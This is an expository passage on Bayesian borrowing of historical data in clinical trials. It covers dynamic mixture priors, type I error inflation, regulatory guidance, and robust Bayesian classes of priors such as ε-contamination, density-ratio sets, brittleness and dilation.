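Wang, Wu and Chen (2026), statisticians at the FDA, add in *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing* that the starting weight isn't a maximum either. The clinic's weight, for example, rises from 0.80 to 0.94 after 6 responses. They propose a version in which the starting weight is the maximum, by dividing the evidence in favour of the past data by the strongest such evidence any result could have given. For the clinic, 6 responses would give the strongest evidence, so the weight would stay at 0.80. It would fall to 0.46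 after 10 responses and to 0.13 after 12, when the estimate would be 0.56.

For a response rate with a flat vague part, this method is the same as an ordinary mixture that starts at a lower weight, here 0.52, so it doesn't help the clinic tell relevant records from irrelevant ones. It does let a regulator read the stated weight as an upper limit, but the clinic gains less precision when the records are right.

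Other methods use the new data to set the starting weight. *An Empirical Bayes Robust Meta-Analytical-Predictive Prior to Adaptively Leverage External Data* (2021) bases that weight on Box's p-value for conflict between prior and data. *WOW* (2025) contrasts this with the self-adapting mixture (SAM) prior, which compares how probable the data are at the old rate and at a rate that differs from it by the smallest amount that would matter clinically.

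If the clinic chose 15 percentage points as the smallest important difference, its SAM starting weight would be 0.72 after 6 responses, 0.27 after 9 and 0.05 after 12. With 9 responses, the final estimate would be 0.41 instead of the ordinary mixture's 0.34, so the method helps with moderate conflict. But it uses the same 9 responses twice, first to set the weight and then to update it. The analyst still has to choose the smallest important difference, and with a larger one, 9 responses would count less strongly against the records.

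## What borrowing from past trials does to error rates

The weight an analyst gives to past cases also affects how often a trial reaches the wrong conclusion. A type I error means declaring an effect where there is none, and a trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. According to the FDA, conventional drug trials almost always limit the chance of a type I error to 2.5% and usually aim for a power of 80% or 90%. Borrowing from past trials changes both figures, and using an outdated control rate can raise the chance of a type I error far above the limit.

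### How an outdated control rate creates a false effect

Suppose 100 patients in a trial receive a new drug and another 100 receive a placebo, and 40 patients respond in each group. The trial alone provides no evidence that the drug works. But the analyst adds 100 placebo patients from past records, of whom 30 responded, to the control group at full weight. The control rate becomes 70 out of 200, or 35%, so the drug now appears to raise the response rate by five percentage points.

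The prior has half the weight and the gap is 10 points, so the prior pulls the estimate by 5 points, which creates the false effect. Borrowing also makes the estimate look more precise, so a smaller apparent effect is enough for success. The table shows how often such a trial would find at least a 97.5% probability that the drug works, using normal approximations. The true control rate is 40% throughout, and a drug that works raises the rate to 60%.

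| Past control patients | Type I error | Power |
|---|---|---|
| None used | 2.5% | 82% |
| 100, of whom 40 responded | 1.6% | 93% |
| 100, of whom 30 responded | 11% | 99% |
| 100, of whom 50 responded | 0.1% | 72% |

When the records match the current patients, borrowing raises the power and lowers the type I error. The type I error falls because the posterior allows for chance variation in the past rate, which is a fixed number and adds none to the result. When the records are 10 points too low, a useless drug succeeds more than four times as often as it should. The 99% power in that row is no real benefit, because the same false effect makes every drug look better. Records that are too high make drugs look worse and hide those that work.

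A larger archive would raise the type I error further, to 42% with 1,000 past patients of whom 300 responded. Counting the 100 past patients as 17, based on the drift in the childhood cancer trials, would reduce the type I error from 11% to 3.6%. It would also reduce power from 93% to 86% when the records are right.

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *WAIC-Optimized Weight Gating for Mixture Priors in External Data Borrowing*, give an example in which 43.5% of the control patients and 46.6% of the treated patients responded. A standard comparison found no significant difference (p = 0.105). They then borrowed from a past control rate of 40% in three ways: with a mixture prior that starts at a fixed weight of 0.4, with the self-adapting SAM prior, and with a mixture whose weight depends on Box's p-value. All three methods pulled the control estimate down towards 40% and made the difference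 significant at the 5% level.

Two of these methods adjust the starting weight to the new data, but the past and current control rates were only 3.5 points apart. The SAM prior in the example used 10 points as the smallest important difference, so that gap counted as minor. The trial must also have been large, since a difference of 3.1 points with that p-value implies roughly 800 to 1,400 patients per group if the groups were equal in size. Even in a trial of that size, borrowing that shifts the control estimate slightly can change the conclusion when the result is close to the threshold.

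*Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* reanalyses 18 long-term studies of thyroid tumours in rats. In one study, 4 of 50 control rats and 4 of 50 rats on the first dose had a tumour. The tumour rate in the other studies' control groups averaged only 2% to 3%. When the analysts pooled those controls with the current ones, they estimated that the dose made tumours 3.25 times as common, a significant increase with a 95% lower limit of 1.07. When they left out past groups that differed significantly from the current controls, this false effect rose to an estimated ratio of 3.98. None of the Bayesian borrowing methods flagged that dose.

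### Methods that limit the inflation

The same work simulated cancer studies of this kind to see whether past controls could replace live animals. The dosed groups had 50 animals each, the current control group had 50 or 10, and between 5 and 100 past control groups of 50 were available. For each combination of settings, the researchers generated 2,000 studies of a harmless substance and counted how often at least one dose appeared harmful, against a target of 5%.

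Simple pooling pushed the error rate above the 5% target even without drift, because it ignores ordinary variation between studies. Mixture priors with a vague part kept the rate close to 5% unless tumours were very rare. But when the tumour rate in the current controls was 1.5 times the past rate, their error rate reached about 30% in the worst case, which had only 10 current control animals. They controlled the error rate satisfactorily under drift only when past studies varied so much that the prior was weak anyway.

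In return, a study with 10 control animals and a mixture prior usually had as much power as a standard study with 50. Using 40 fewer animals is a substantial benefit, but the power simulations assumed that the tumour rate in control animals had not changed since the past studies, and the error simulations tested only increases in that rate. If tumours had become less common among untreated animals, borrowing from old controls could hide a real hazard, which is usually a more serious mistake in a safety study than a false alarm.

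Zhou and colleagues propose deciding whether to borrow before deciding how much. Their method uses WAIC, a measure of how well a model should predict further data of the same kind, to compare two analyses of the new control data, one with the past data at full weight and one without them. If the analysis without past data does better, the method gives the past data zero weight. Otherwise, the analyst uses a mixture prior as usual.

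They tested this gate with 150 current controls, 300 treated patients and 600 past controls with a response rate of 30%. In each setting, they chose the success threshold that gave a type I error rate of 5%, so that any harm from borrowing would appear as a loss of power. The table shows the power to detect a 10-point improvement.

| Current control rate | No borrowing | SAM prior | SAM prior with the gate |
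|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | 59% | 72% |
| 22% | 72% | 53% | 64% |
| 30% | 68% | 93% | 92% |
| 44% | 65% | 51% | 53% |

The gate lowers power by only about one percentage point when the past and current rates match. It recovers much of the loss at 20% and 22%, but little at 44%. In all three mismatched settings, the trial would still have done better without the past data.

Another way to contain the damage is to limit the prior's effective sample size. Mariani, Golchi and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist-calibrated Bayesian group sequential design with dynamic borrowing*, studied trials that analyse their data at several planned points and can stop early. They first simulated 10,000 trials per setting with analyses after 100, 200 and 300 patients. Here the prior described the treatment effect itself, and a drug that worked had a true effect of 0.3. These are the results at the final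 analysis:

| Prior | Type I error | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 4.4% | 81% |
| Expects an effect of 0.3, worth 30 patients | 6.1% | 86% |
| Expects an effect of 0.3, worth 120 patients | 16.7% | 95% |
| Expects no effect, worth 120 patients | 2.3% | 72% |
| Expects an effect of −0.3, worth 120 patients | 0.1% | 33% |

A favourable prior carrying as much information as 120 patients adds 13 percentage points of power but nearly quadruples the type I error rate. An equally strong unfavourable prior leaves a trial of an effective drug with only a one-in-three chance of success.

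Mariani and colleagues then planned a hypothetical trial of tuberculosis prevention with up to 400 patients, using past data weighted by their similarity to the new data. Without a limit on borrowing, the past data counted for about 1,640 patients by the final analysis. The type I error was severely inflated, most of all at the early analyses, when the trial had few patients of its own. They then capped the prior so that it never counted for more patients than the trial had. With the cap, the past data counted for about 155 patients at the final analysis, and the type I error was only slightly above its 5% target. Power fell from 99% to 97%, still higher than the conventional test's 79%.

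These power figures are too optimistic for a real trial. The assumed incidence of tuberculosis was about 1 in 1,000, so 400 patients would produce less than one case on average. The simulation used a variance that suits an outcome affecting about half of all patients, so it greatly overstated how much information each patient provides. The comparison between limited and unlimited borrowing is more useful than the power figures.

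### Carrying phase II results into phase III

Companies usually test a drug in a small phase II trial before a large phase III trial. They mostly proceed to phase III when phase II has gone well, and some of those good results are luck. A prior that borrows the phase II results is therefore likely to be too favourable, even though both trials test the same drug.

In *A Bayesian predictive framework for adaptive interim-analysis timing with robust borrowing*, Long, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulated borrowing from phase II trials of cancer drugs, with 10,000 trials in each setting where the drug had no effect. Adding the phase II patients at full weight substantially inflated the type I error rate when those patients had done better than the phase III patients, and larger phase II trials made the inflation worse. A method that borrowed less when the phase II and phase III results conflicted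 reduced the inflation, but the error rate still exceeded the 2.5% limit in several settings.

Their solution is to test the borrowing rule before phase III begins. They simulate trials in which the disease progresses about 20% faster or slower in phase II than in phase III. For one family of priors, they keep only the rules whose type I error stays at or below 2.5% in both cases, then choose the most powerful. The calibrated methods had error rates close to those of a trial without borrowing and discarded most of the borrowed information when the two phases disagreed. Most of their gain in power came at the early analyses. With a further rule for timing those analyses, the average time to a decision was about 15 to 20 months, compared with 21 to 28 months without borrowing.

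This test has a serious gap. The analysis also used a prior for the control group with as much information as about 500 events (patients whose disease progressed or who died), and every simulation centred that prior on the true control rate. The reported error rates therefore don't cover an outdated control prior. Some of the power gain may also come from this unusually accurate prior rather than the phase II data.

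### Why strict error control cancels the gain

In 2020 Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth showed that borrowing typically can't increase power if the trial must strictly control its type I error. Long and colleagues summarise the conditions. The analysis has to take the past data as given, so that only the new data vary, and a uniformly most powerful test has to exist. This is a test that has at least as much power as any other test with the same error limit, whatever the true effect. (The result also covers cases where such a test exists only among unbiased tests, which are never less likely to declare success when the drug works than when it doesn't.)

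Once the past data are fixed, any Bayesian rule divides the possible new results into successes and failures, so it is a test of the new data, however complicated the prior is. If its type I error rate stays within the limit, it can't have more power than the most powerful test that meets the same limit, and that test doesn't use the past data.

Suppose the clinic with 20 patients will declare its treatment better than the rival, which has a 45% response rate, if it is at least 97.5% likely that its own rate is higher. The table compares a flat prior with two sets of past records at full weight.

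| Prior | Responders needed among 20 | Chance of success if the true rate is 45% | Chance of success if the true rate is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 14 | 2.1% | 61% |
| 60 of 100 past patients responded | 5 | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 30 of 100 past patients responded | impossible | 0% | 0% |

With the favourable records, the clinic could declare success after 5 responses in 20. To bring the type I error below 2.5%, it would have to raise the required probability from 97.5% to about 99.98%, and would then need 14 responders. With the unfavourable records, it could lower the required probability to about 3% and would again need 14. Under each prior, more responses mean a higher probability of success, so the clinic can only choose how many responders to require, and the error limit sets that number at 14 whichever prior it uses.

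Mariani and colleagues use the same relationship to calculate the evidence needed at each analysis. With a flat prior, the final analysis requires posterior odds of 21 to 1 that the drug works. Keeping the same error rate requires odds of 95 to 1 with a favourable prior worth 120 patients, and about 2.5 to 1 with an unfavourable one. They suggest reporting both the conventional decision and the one that uses the prior, so readers can see what the past data contributed. They also mention a compromise by Calderazzo and colleagues, in which the type I error rate can rise to a preset limit, with a smaller gain in power.

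In a trial with a control group, "strictly" means that the limit must hold at every possible control rate. In the earlier example with past controls at 30%, the analyst could raise the success threshold until the type I error was 2.5% at a true control rate of 40%, but the error would still be about 15% if the true rate were 50%. The 25-point gain Zhou and colleagues found with matching controls doesn't contradict the theorem, because they fixed the error at one control rate at a time. Long and colleagues similarly point out that they compared their method with a conventional sequential trial, not with a most powerful test, and checked the error only in the settings they simulated.

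### Which error to control

In *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?* (November 2026), Kert Viele accepted the mathematics but questioned what regulators should be controlling. Viele works for Berry Consultants, which designs such trials, and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The argument covers only borrowing for the control group.

Viele compares the choice to picking an operation for a patient who belongs to one of two types that doctors can't tell apart. Operation A has a death rate of 2.5% for both types. Operation C has a rate of 1.0% for the first type and 2.6% for the second. Preferring A because its worst rate is slightly lower seems unreasonable unless the second type is very common. Choosing between A and Operation D, which has rates of 0.5% and 4.0%, is harder and depends more on how common each type is.

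The placebo trial presents a similar choice. Without borrowing, its type I error rate is 2.5% whatever the control rate. With borrowing, it is 1.6% if the old records are right and 11% if they are 10 points too low. Viele reports that the firm has been asked to compare borrowing with allowing a higher error rate. Reaching 93% power in this trial without the old records would mean accepting a type I error rate of about 8% whatever the control rate. Borrowing gives the same power with a lower error rate when the records are right, and its error rate exceeds 8% only when they are far enough below the true rate.

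Viele argues that wanting fewer false positives can therefore be a reason to borrow. Suppose half of all drugs tested this way work. Without borrowing, about 2.9% of the successful trials would be of useless drugs. Borrowing from accurate records would reduce that share to 1.7%, but borrowing from the outdated ones would raise it to 10%. The argument is sound for a regulator who knows how often records are outdated, but the type I error limit exists partly because regulators often don't know this.

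One response is to estimate how often a new case differs from past ones and weight the average error by that estimate. The FDA's draft guidance describes a "design prior", a distribution from which the analyst draws possible true values to simulate the trial. It can differ from the prior used in the final analysis. The analyst can then calculate either the average power or the share of successful trials in which the drug really works.

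The table applies this idea to the placebo trial by averaging over possible gaps between the past and current control rates. The first column of results assumes the gap is due only to chance. The other columns add drift with a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the childhood cancer trials.

| Weight of the 100 past controls | Average type I error without drift | Average type I error with drift | Average power with drift |
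|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 2.5% | 2.5% | 82% |
| Worth 17 patients | 2.2% | 2.5% | 85% |
| Worth 100 patients | 2.5% | 6.6% | 85% |

With realistic drift, giving past trials full weight produces more than twice the error rate of the discounted prior and no extra power. The discounted prior brings a small gain, equivalent to adding about eight patients to each group, without raising the average error rate. If control patients also do 3.8 points better on average than their predecessors, as in the childhood cancer trials, the discounted prior's average error rate rises to 3.0%.

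The full-weight prior looks safe in the column without drift because the prior also assumes no drift. An analyst who uses the same distribution for both the design prior and the analysis prior will get an average error rate of 2.5% in this example, however strong the prior is. The average is informative only if the design prior comes from separate evidence about drift, and a company that chooses its own design prior has a reason to assume very little drift.

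### What regulators ask for

In its January 2026 draft guidance, the FDA no longer expects every Bayesian trial to meet the usual type I error limit. It suggests the limit for trials that use Bayesian methods mainly to adapt their design, and says the limit may also be useful with noninformative priors. For trials that borrow from past trials, a company can instead propose to declare success when the posterior probability of a benefit is high enough, or when the expected benefits outweigh the harm of a wrong decision. The guidance is non-binding, and the company and the FDA have to agree on the approach.

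The draft defines prior-data conflict as occurring when data are "notably inconsistent with the prior distribution", and also gives Evans and Moshonov's more formal definition. It asks companies to simulate the trial under a wide range of treatment effects, including no effect, to cover plausible degrees of conflict. After the trial, they should report whether a conflict occurred and show the results with different amounts of borrowing. The FDA also notes that it can help to choose the borrowing method before anyone on the project has seen the past trials' results.

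The FDA recommends against using the rise in type I error to measure how much a trial borrows. One reason is that a prior based on past evidence of benefit already assumes that the drug has some effect, so it is inconsistent to judge that prior by what happens when the drug has none. The other is that dynamic methods borrow less when the new results are close to zero, which limits the rise.

The first reason applies to borrowed treatment effects, such as adult results in a children's trial. It doesn't apply when a trial borrows only control patients, because a prior for the placebo response rate contains no information about whether the drug works. The second reason is true in general, but the mixture priors in the animal simulations also borrowed less when past and new data conflicted, and their error still reached 30%. The FDA requests simulations with no treatment effect, and these will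 show the type I error anyway. The draft discourages companies from using that figure to measure borrowing, but reviewers can still use it to judge the risk.

In a comment in JAMA, Gelman and colleagues support the change and call it "a major break from the past." They agree that when there is substantial prior information, the assumption of no effect may already conflict with it. They note that the draft gives less concrete advice about what should count as success. They want companies and the FDA to agree on that before the trial, and to re-examine both the prior and the data model when the results arrive.

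The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, has so far published mainly questions. In its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026), the agency acknowledges that it is unclear when it will accept Bayesian methods in trials meant to confirm that a drug works. It asks how to handle the loss of type I error control when a trial borrows, and which other error rates might be acceptable. It also proposes that the reflection paper cover prior-data conflict, robust priors and tipping-point analyses.

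The EMA plans to publish a draft of its position in September 2027 and the final version in June 2028. The FDA's text was still a draft in July 2026, according to Mariani and colleagues. A company planning a trial for both markets therefore has an American draft that allows alternatives to the usual error limit, but doesn't yet know which alternatives the EMA would accept.

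## Using a set of priors instead of one

A sensitivity analysis reruns the calculation under a few priors, so a prior that nobody tried could still change the answer. In robust Bayesian analysis, the analyst instead defines a class of priors, usually an infinite one, and works out the lowest and highest posterior answers that any prior in the class can give.

The statistician I. J. Good was writing about sets of probabilities by 1962, and Peter Huber derived exact bounds for an important class in 1973. In 1984, James Berger gave the practical reason for using such sets. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) recounts his argument that priors "can never be quantified or elicited exactly", least of all in a limited time. The clinic's analyst might be able to defend a prior like Beta(30,70) but could hardly explain why it should be exactly that one.

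### Allowing a small chance that the prior is wrong

The best-known class is the ε-contamination class. Its members have the form

(1 − ε) × stated prior + ε × q

where q can be any distribution at all. The stated prior is right with weight 1 − ε, and the analyst makes no assumption about what replaces it otherwise. A mixture of the old records and a flat prior is one member of this class, with q flat.

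Suppose the clinic wants to know how probable it is that its response rate exceeds 0.45. Let m be the probability that the stated prior gave to the observed data, and P the posterior probability of the claim under that prior alone. To make the claim look as probable as possible, q should put all its weight on the rate above 0.45 that best explains the data. Call the likelihood at that rate L₁. To make the claim look as improbable as possible, q should put all its weight on the best-fitting rate at or below 0.45, where the likelihood is L₀. Bayes' rule then gives

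highest = ((1 − ε)mP + εL₁) / ((1 − ε)m + εL₁)

lowest = (1 − ε)mP / ((1 − ε)m + εL₀)

These are Huber's bounds, with the terms rearranged from the version that Al-Labadi and Evans (2015) prove in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*.

For 12 responses in 20, m is 0.0068 and P is 1.3%. The best-fitting rate above 0.45 is 0.60, where the likelihood is 0.18. With ε = 0.1, the stated prior contributes 0.9 × 0.0068, or 0.0061, to the denominator, and q contributes 0.1 × 0.18, or 0.018. The highest probability is about 0.018/0.024, or 75%. The table gives the range for other results.

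| Responders among 20 | Stated prior alone | Lowest in the class | Highest in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data yet | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.04% | 0.03% | 4.6% |
| 9 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 22% |
| 12 | 1.3% | 0.6% | 75% |

After 6 responses, the range is less than half as wide as before the data, but after 12 it is more than seven times as wide. The stated prior alone does not show this change, because its answer is close to zero in every row.

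The range widens because the ratio of the best likelihood to m grows. This ratio measures how much better the best-fitting single rate explains the data than the stated prior does. After 6 responses it is 1.1, so q's share of the posterior weight can be only slightly larger than its share of the prior weight. After 12 it is 27, and q can have most of the posterior weight with only a tenth of the prior weight. Even with ε = 0.01, the highest probability after 12 responses would be 22%.

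The same calculation shows how much the probability of the clinic's credible interval depends on the prior. After 12 responses, the clinic's 95% interval is 0.27 to 0.44, but the probability of that interval ranges from 24% to 98% across the class of priors. After 6 responses, the probability of the corresponding interval ranges from 87% to 96%.

Al-Labadi and Evans looked for the regions least sensitive to this kind of contamination. They rank the possible rates by how much the data raised their probability, and add rates to the region in that order until it holds 95% of the posterior. The ranking depends only on the likelihood. For the clinic, the region starts at 0.60 and must extend from about 0.28 to 0.87 to hold 95% of a posterior centred on 0.35. Its probability varies only from 92% to 99% across the class, and no other region with the same posterior probability varies less. But 0.45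 is well inside the region, so the clinic still can't choose between the treatments.

Allowing any q also makes the set of priors too broad. If 60 of 100 patients responded, the highest probability would be nearly 100%, but the lowest would be about 2%, so the range would be wider than after 12 responses in 20. The low figure comes from a q that puts all its weight on a rate of exactly 0.45, which nobody believes. With a flat q, the probability would be above 99%. Analysts can avoid such extremes by restricting q, for example to distributions with a single broad peak, but then they must justify the restriction.

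### Keeping the prior between two curves

A density-ratio class rules out spikes directly. The analyst draws a lower curve and an upper curve, and the class contains every prior whose density fits between them after rescaling. For any claim, the highest probability uses the upper curve where the claim is true and the lower curve where it is false:

highest = (upper area where true) / (upper area where true + lower area where false)

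To find the lowest probability, the analyst swaps the two curves. To update the class, the analyst multiplies both curves by the likelihood, which gives another density-ratio class. Larry Wasserman proved in 1992 that no other kind of class keeps its form both under updating and when the analyst integrates out some of the unknowns.

Suppose the clinic's lower curve is nine-tenths of the Beta(30,70) density, and the upper curve is the same curve raised by 0.1 everywhere. After 12 responses, the probability that the rate exceeds 0.45 lies between 1.2% and 42%. After 6 responses, it lies between 0.04% and 0.3%. These ranges are narrower than the contamination bounds because the extra probability has to be spread out.

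The shape of the curves determines whether the class responds to conflict between the stated prior and the data. If the upper curve were ten times the lower one everywhere, the highest posterior odds would be ten times the odds under the stated prior, whatever the data were. For the class to respond, the ratio of the upper curve to the lower one has to be larger where the stated prior assigns low probability.

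Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, extend this approach to models that can simulate data but whose likelihood can't be calculated. One example is a model of toad movement, which they fit using 24 summary measures of the data. They rescale each of the two curves to a total area of 1 and use it as a prior. For each prior, they simulate many pairs of parameter values and data sets, then train neural networks on the pairs to approximate the posterior for any data set. Training is slow, but analyzing each new data set afterward takes almost no computation.

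The size of the updated class is the area under the upper curve divided by the area under the lower one. Wang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to write this ratio in terms of the two priors and the two posteriors, so the unknown likelihood cancels. In the clinic, the ratio is 1.11 before the data, 1.03 after 6 responses and 1.78 after 12.

They also use this ratio to test whether every prior in the class conflicts with the data. For the clinic, their formula gives a p-value of about 0.06, compared with 0.011 for the stated prior alone. The p-value is higher for the class because it includes priors that give 12 responses a reasonable probability. Wang and colleagues accept that the test will rarely find a conflict if the class is large, and suggest also testing the two rescaled curves as ordinary priors.

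### Sets of beta priors

A simpler class contains only beta priors, with a range of means and effective sample sizes. Suppose the clinic allows prior means from 0.25 to 0.35 and gives the records the weight of between 20 and 100 patients. With 6 responses, the posterior mean lies between 0.26 and 0.34. With 12, it lies between 0.31 and 0.475, a range twice as wide.

The range of sample sizes is what makes the set react. If every prior in the set counted as 100 patients, the posterior means would span 0.083 after any result. The philosopher and statistician Peter Walley let both numbers vary for response rates in a 1991 book. Walter and Augustin, in *Imprecision and prior-data conflict in generalized Bayesian inference*, extended the idea to a much wider family of models. Walter and Coolen give the width of the range as a formula. With prior means from y₁ to y₂, sizes from n₁ to n₂ and n new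 patients, it is

n₂(y₂ − y₁)/(n₂ + n) + D × n(n₂ − n₁)/((n₁ + n)(n₂ + n))

where D is the distance from the observed rate to the nearest allowed prior mean. For the clinic, D is zero after 6 responses and 0.25 after 12, and each term then contributes 0.083.

Walter, Augustin and Coolen (2011), in *On Prior-Data Conflict in Predictive Bernoulli Inferences*, criticise this kind of set because it adds width to the answer as soon as the observed rate leaves the allowed range, however few patients there are. The first patient always gives an observed rate of 0 or 1, so the analysis treats any first result as a conflict. They also find it odd that the priors with the most weight make the answer less precise even when the data confirm them.

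Walter and Coolen's remedy is to choose the set's shape more carefully. They draw each beta prior as a point on a map on which each new patient moves every point in the set by the same step, so the set keeps its shape. Priors with the same mean lie on a straight line, and these lines fan out from a single point. The range of posterior means depends on how much of the fan the set covers after the data have moved it. They use a long, boat-shaped set. Data that agree with the prior move it lengthwise along its own line, so it covers a narrow part of the fan. Conflicting data move it off that line, so it lies at an angle to the lines and covers more of the fan. Strong agreement therefore gives extra precision, which it does not with a rectangular set. However, few doctors could say whether a boat-shaped set describes their beliefs, so in practice an analyst would choose the shape for how it responds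 to data.

### Limiting the distance between past and present

An analyst can also use a set of patient populations instead of a set of priors. Kimura and Tamano (2026), in *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, consider every past population within a distance ρ of the current one. They use the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance you must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For a response rate, the past rate can differ from the current one by at most ρ.

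The BOND method is a conventional test, not a Bayesian one, but it can be applied to many Bayesian ways of borrowing from past data. If the control rate has drifted by at most ρ and past patients make up a share w of the control group, the drift can create a false effect of at most wρ. BOND subtracts that amount from the estimated effect before testing it, which keeps the type I error rate within its limit in large trials as long as the drift doesn't exceed ρ. It then chooses the w that gives the most power in the worst case, when the drift is in the direction that hides a real effect.

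In the earlier placebo trial, this calculation supports borrowing only if ρ is below 5 points. A planner who set ρ at 10 points, the drift in the childhood cancer trials, would therefore leave out the old placebo patients.

Kimura and Tamano simulated trials with 200 current and 500 past patients, setting ρ at 1.5 times the distance estimated from the data. When the two populations matched, BOND had 77% power, compared with 40% without borrowing. As drift increased, BOND's type I error stayed below 3%, and its lowest power was the same as without borrowing. A robust MAP prior had a type I error of up to 8% in one set of simulations, and its power fell to 3% in another.

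Kimura and Tamano also applied BOND to a colorectal cancer trial in which 12.8% of current controls responded, compared with 36.7% of past controls. With ρ set to zero, BOND borrowed the equivalent of 294 past patients and cut the estimated benefit from 15.6 percentage points to 6.5. They describe this as an optimal balance because the interval was narrow and the result was still significant. That is hard to accept, since ρ = 0 means no drift and the observed gap was 24 points. With ρ at 0.05, BOND borrowed the equivalent of only 12 patients and the estimate returned to 15.0. The choice of ρ therefore matters as much here as the choice of a prior's weight does in other methods.

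### When nearby models give opposite answers

BOND works because a small distance between two populations guarantees a small difference in their average results. This doesn't hold for posteriors. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) shows that two almost identical models can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data.

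In their simplest example, an analyst wants the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 and has one observation, 0.5. The first model has a parameter θ with a flat prior, and most of the probability lies near 0 when θ is near 0 and near 1 when θ is near 1. The posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. The second model is the same except for a tiny gap around 0.5, where the density is a billion times lower unless θ is at least 0.999. The gap is so narrow that the two models give nearly the same probability to every event. But the observation is in the gap, so it is far more likely if θ is at least 0.999, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1. A similar gap could instead move the estimate to nearly 0.

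In their general theorem, an analyst specifies a prior for the mean, the variance and any finite number of other features of the distribution, and leaves the rest open. If the measurements are precise enough, some priors that fit this description give a posterior mean close to 0 and others give one close to 1, no matter how many observations there are.

One objection is that nobody would put a gap exactly where the data later turned up. Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior in any sensitivity analysis depends on the data. That is also true in the clinic example, where the worst q equaled the observed rate of 0.60. But a doctor could have believed beforehand that the rate might be about 0.60, whereas no one has a scientific reason to expect a microscopic gap at 0.5.

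The theorem doesn't apply to the clinic. Owhadi and colleagues note that Bayesian answers are robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes, or when a finite number of parameters describes everything the analyst is unsure about. Rounding the measurements more coarsely than the gap would also remove the effect in their example. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) proves that posteriors are stable under certain kinds of small changes and explains why this is compatible with brittleness. In the example, the change doesn't affect the prior on θ, but it multiplies the likelihood of the one value that matters by a billionth.

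The problem also affects non-Bayesian methods, according to *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013). In problems with infinitely many unknowns, a class of priors has to both stay close to a trusted model and limit how much the likelihood of the actual data can vary. Some variation has to remain, because nobody could learn anything from the data if every hypothesis made them equally likely.

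### Sets of probabilities as a theory of belief

So far, the set has represented an analyst's uncertainty about which prior to write down. Some philosophers, including Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce, argue that a rational person's belief can itself be a set of probabilities. On this view, questioning someone more carefully might never narrow the set to one prior, because the evidence doesn't single one out. Levi wrote that a precise number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" (quoted in Elga, *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*).

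The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a set of priors as a committee. Each member has a precise prior, and the person believes whatever all the members agree on. The clinic's committee might have one member who uses all 100 records, one who uses the patients under 50 and one who uses the local patients. After 12 responses, they estimate the rate at 35%, 53% and 38%. They agree that it is probably above 25% but disagree about whether it is above 45%.

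Joyce's main argument for using a set is that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses gives heads a probability of one half, and someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias may choose the same number. A set can represent the first belief as exactly one half and the second as everything from 0 to 1.

A conventional Bayesian can reply that the two people have different priors for the coin's bias. The first has something like Beta(50,50) and will barely change their mind after another toss, while the second has a flat prior and will change it considerably. This explains the difference in learning, but not why many people would rather bet on the familiar coin, since the chance of winning is one half either way. The two sides disagree, in part, about whether that preference is rational. The width of a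 set of priors is also an unreliable guide to the amount of evidence, because two well-informed witnesses who contradict each other can leave the set very wide.

### Evidence that always makes belief less precise

The clinic's range widened after 12 responses and narrowed after 6. In some cases the range widens whatever the data are, which statisticians call dilation. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) works out the conditions under which this happens.

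*The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) gives an example in which someone tosses a coin twice. Each toss has a probability of one half of landing heads, but you know nothing about how the tosses are related. Your set therefore includes priors under which the tosses always match and priors under which they never do. Before the first toss, every prior in the set gives a probability of one half that the second toss will land heads. Once you see the first toss, whether it lands heads or tails, those probabilities range from 0 to 1.

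Dilation looks irrational, because you give a precise probability for the second toss now even though you know you will have no idea about it after the first. It also conflicts with Good's theorem that free information is worth having before a decision. Two researchers who encountered dilation in an expert system, a computer program that gives advice, even suggested not collecting the information.

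Constantinos Goutis replied in a published comment on the 1994 paper that the first toss creates no new uncertainty. You never knew how the tosses were related, but that ignorance didn't matter until you had to use one toss to predict the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the sets after heads and after tails are different, even though both give the range 0 to 1. For example, a prior under which the tosses always match gives heads on the second toss a probability of 1 after heads and 0 after tails. These replies explain where dilation comes from, but a person who has to bet on the second toss is still in a worse position after seeing the first.

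It is unclear how often dilation matters in practice. For a continuous quantity, every ε-contamination class produces dilation for some pairs of events, though the analyst may not care about any of them. Density-ratio classes around a uniform distribution never produce it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld concluded that robust Bayesians need not worry about dilation yet, but shouldn't dismiss it either.

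### Sets too wide to learn from

A set of priors can also be so wide that no amount of evidence narrows the range of estimates. Suppose the clinic's analyst wants to assume nothing and includes every beta prior. One prior in the set has a mean of 0.01 and as much weight as data from a million patients, and another has the same weight and a mean of 0.99. However many new patients there are, the set contains priors strong enough to outweigh them. The estimate can therefore still be almost anything between 0 and 1, whether 12 of 20 patients respond or 12,000 of 20,000.

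Walley was unconcerned by this. A set that represents complete ignorance is a trivial model, and he thought that sets close to it could still give sensible answers. One such set includes every prior mean between 0 and 1 but fixes the effective sample size at two patients. After 12 responses in 20 patients, the estimate lies between 12/22 and 14/22, or 0.55 and 0.64. Fixing the effective sample size is only a weak assumption, but it determines how quickly the analyst learns from the data, and it doesn't come from the evidence.

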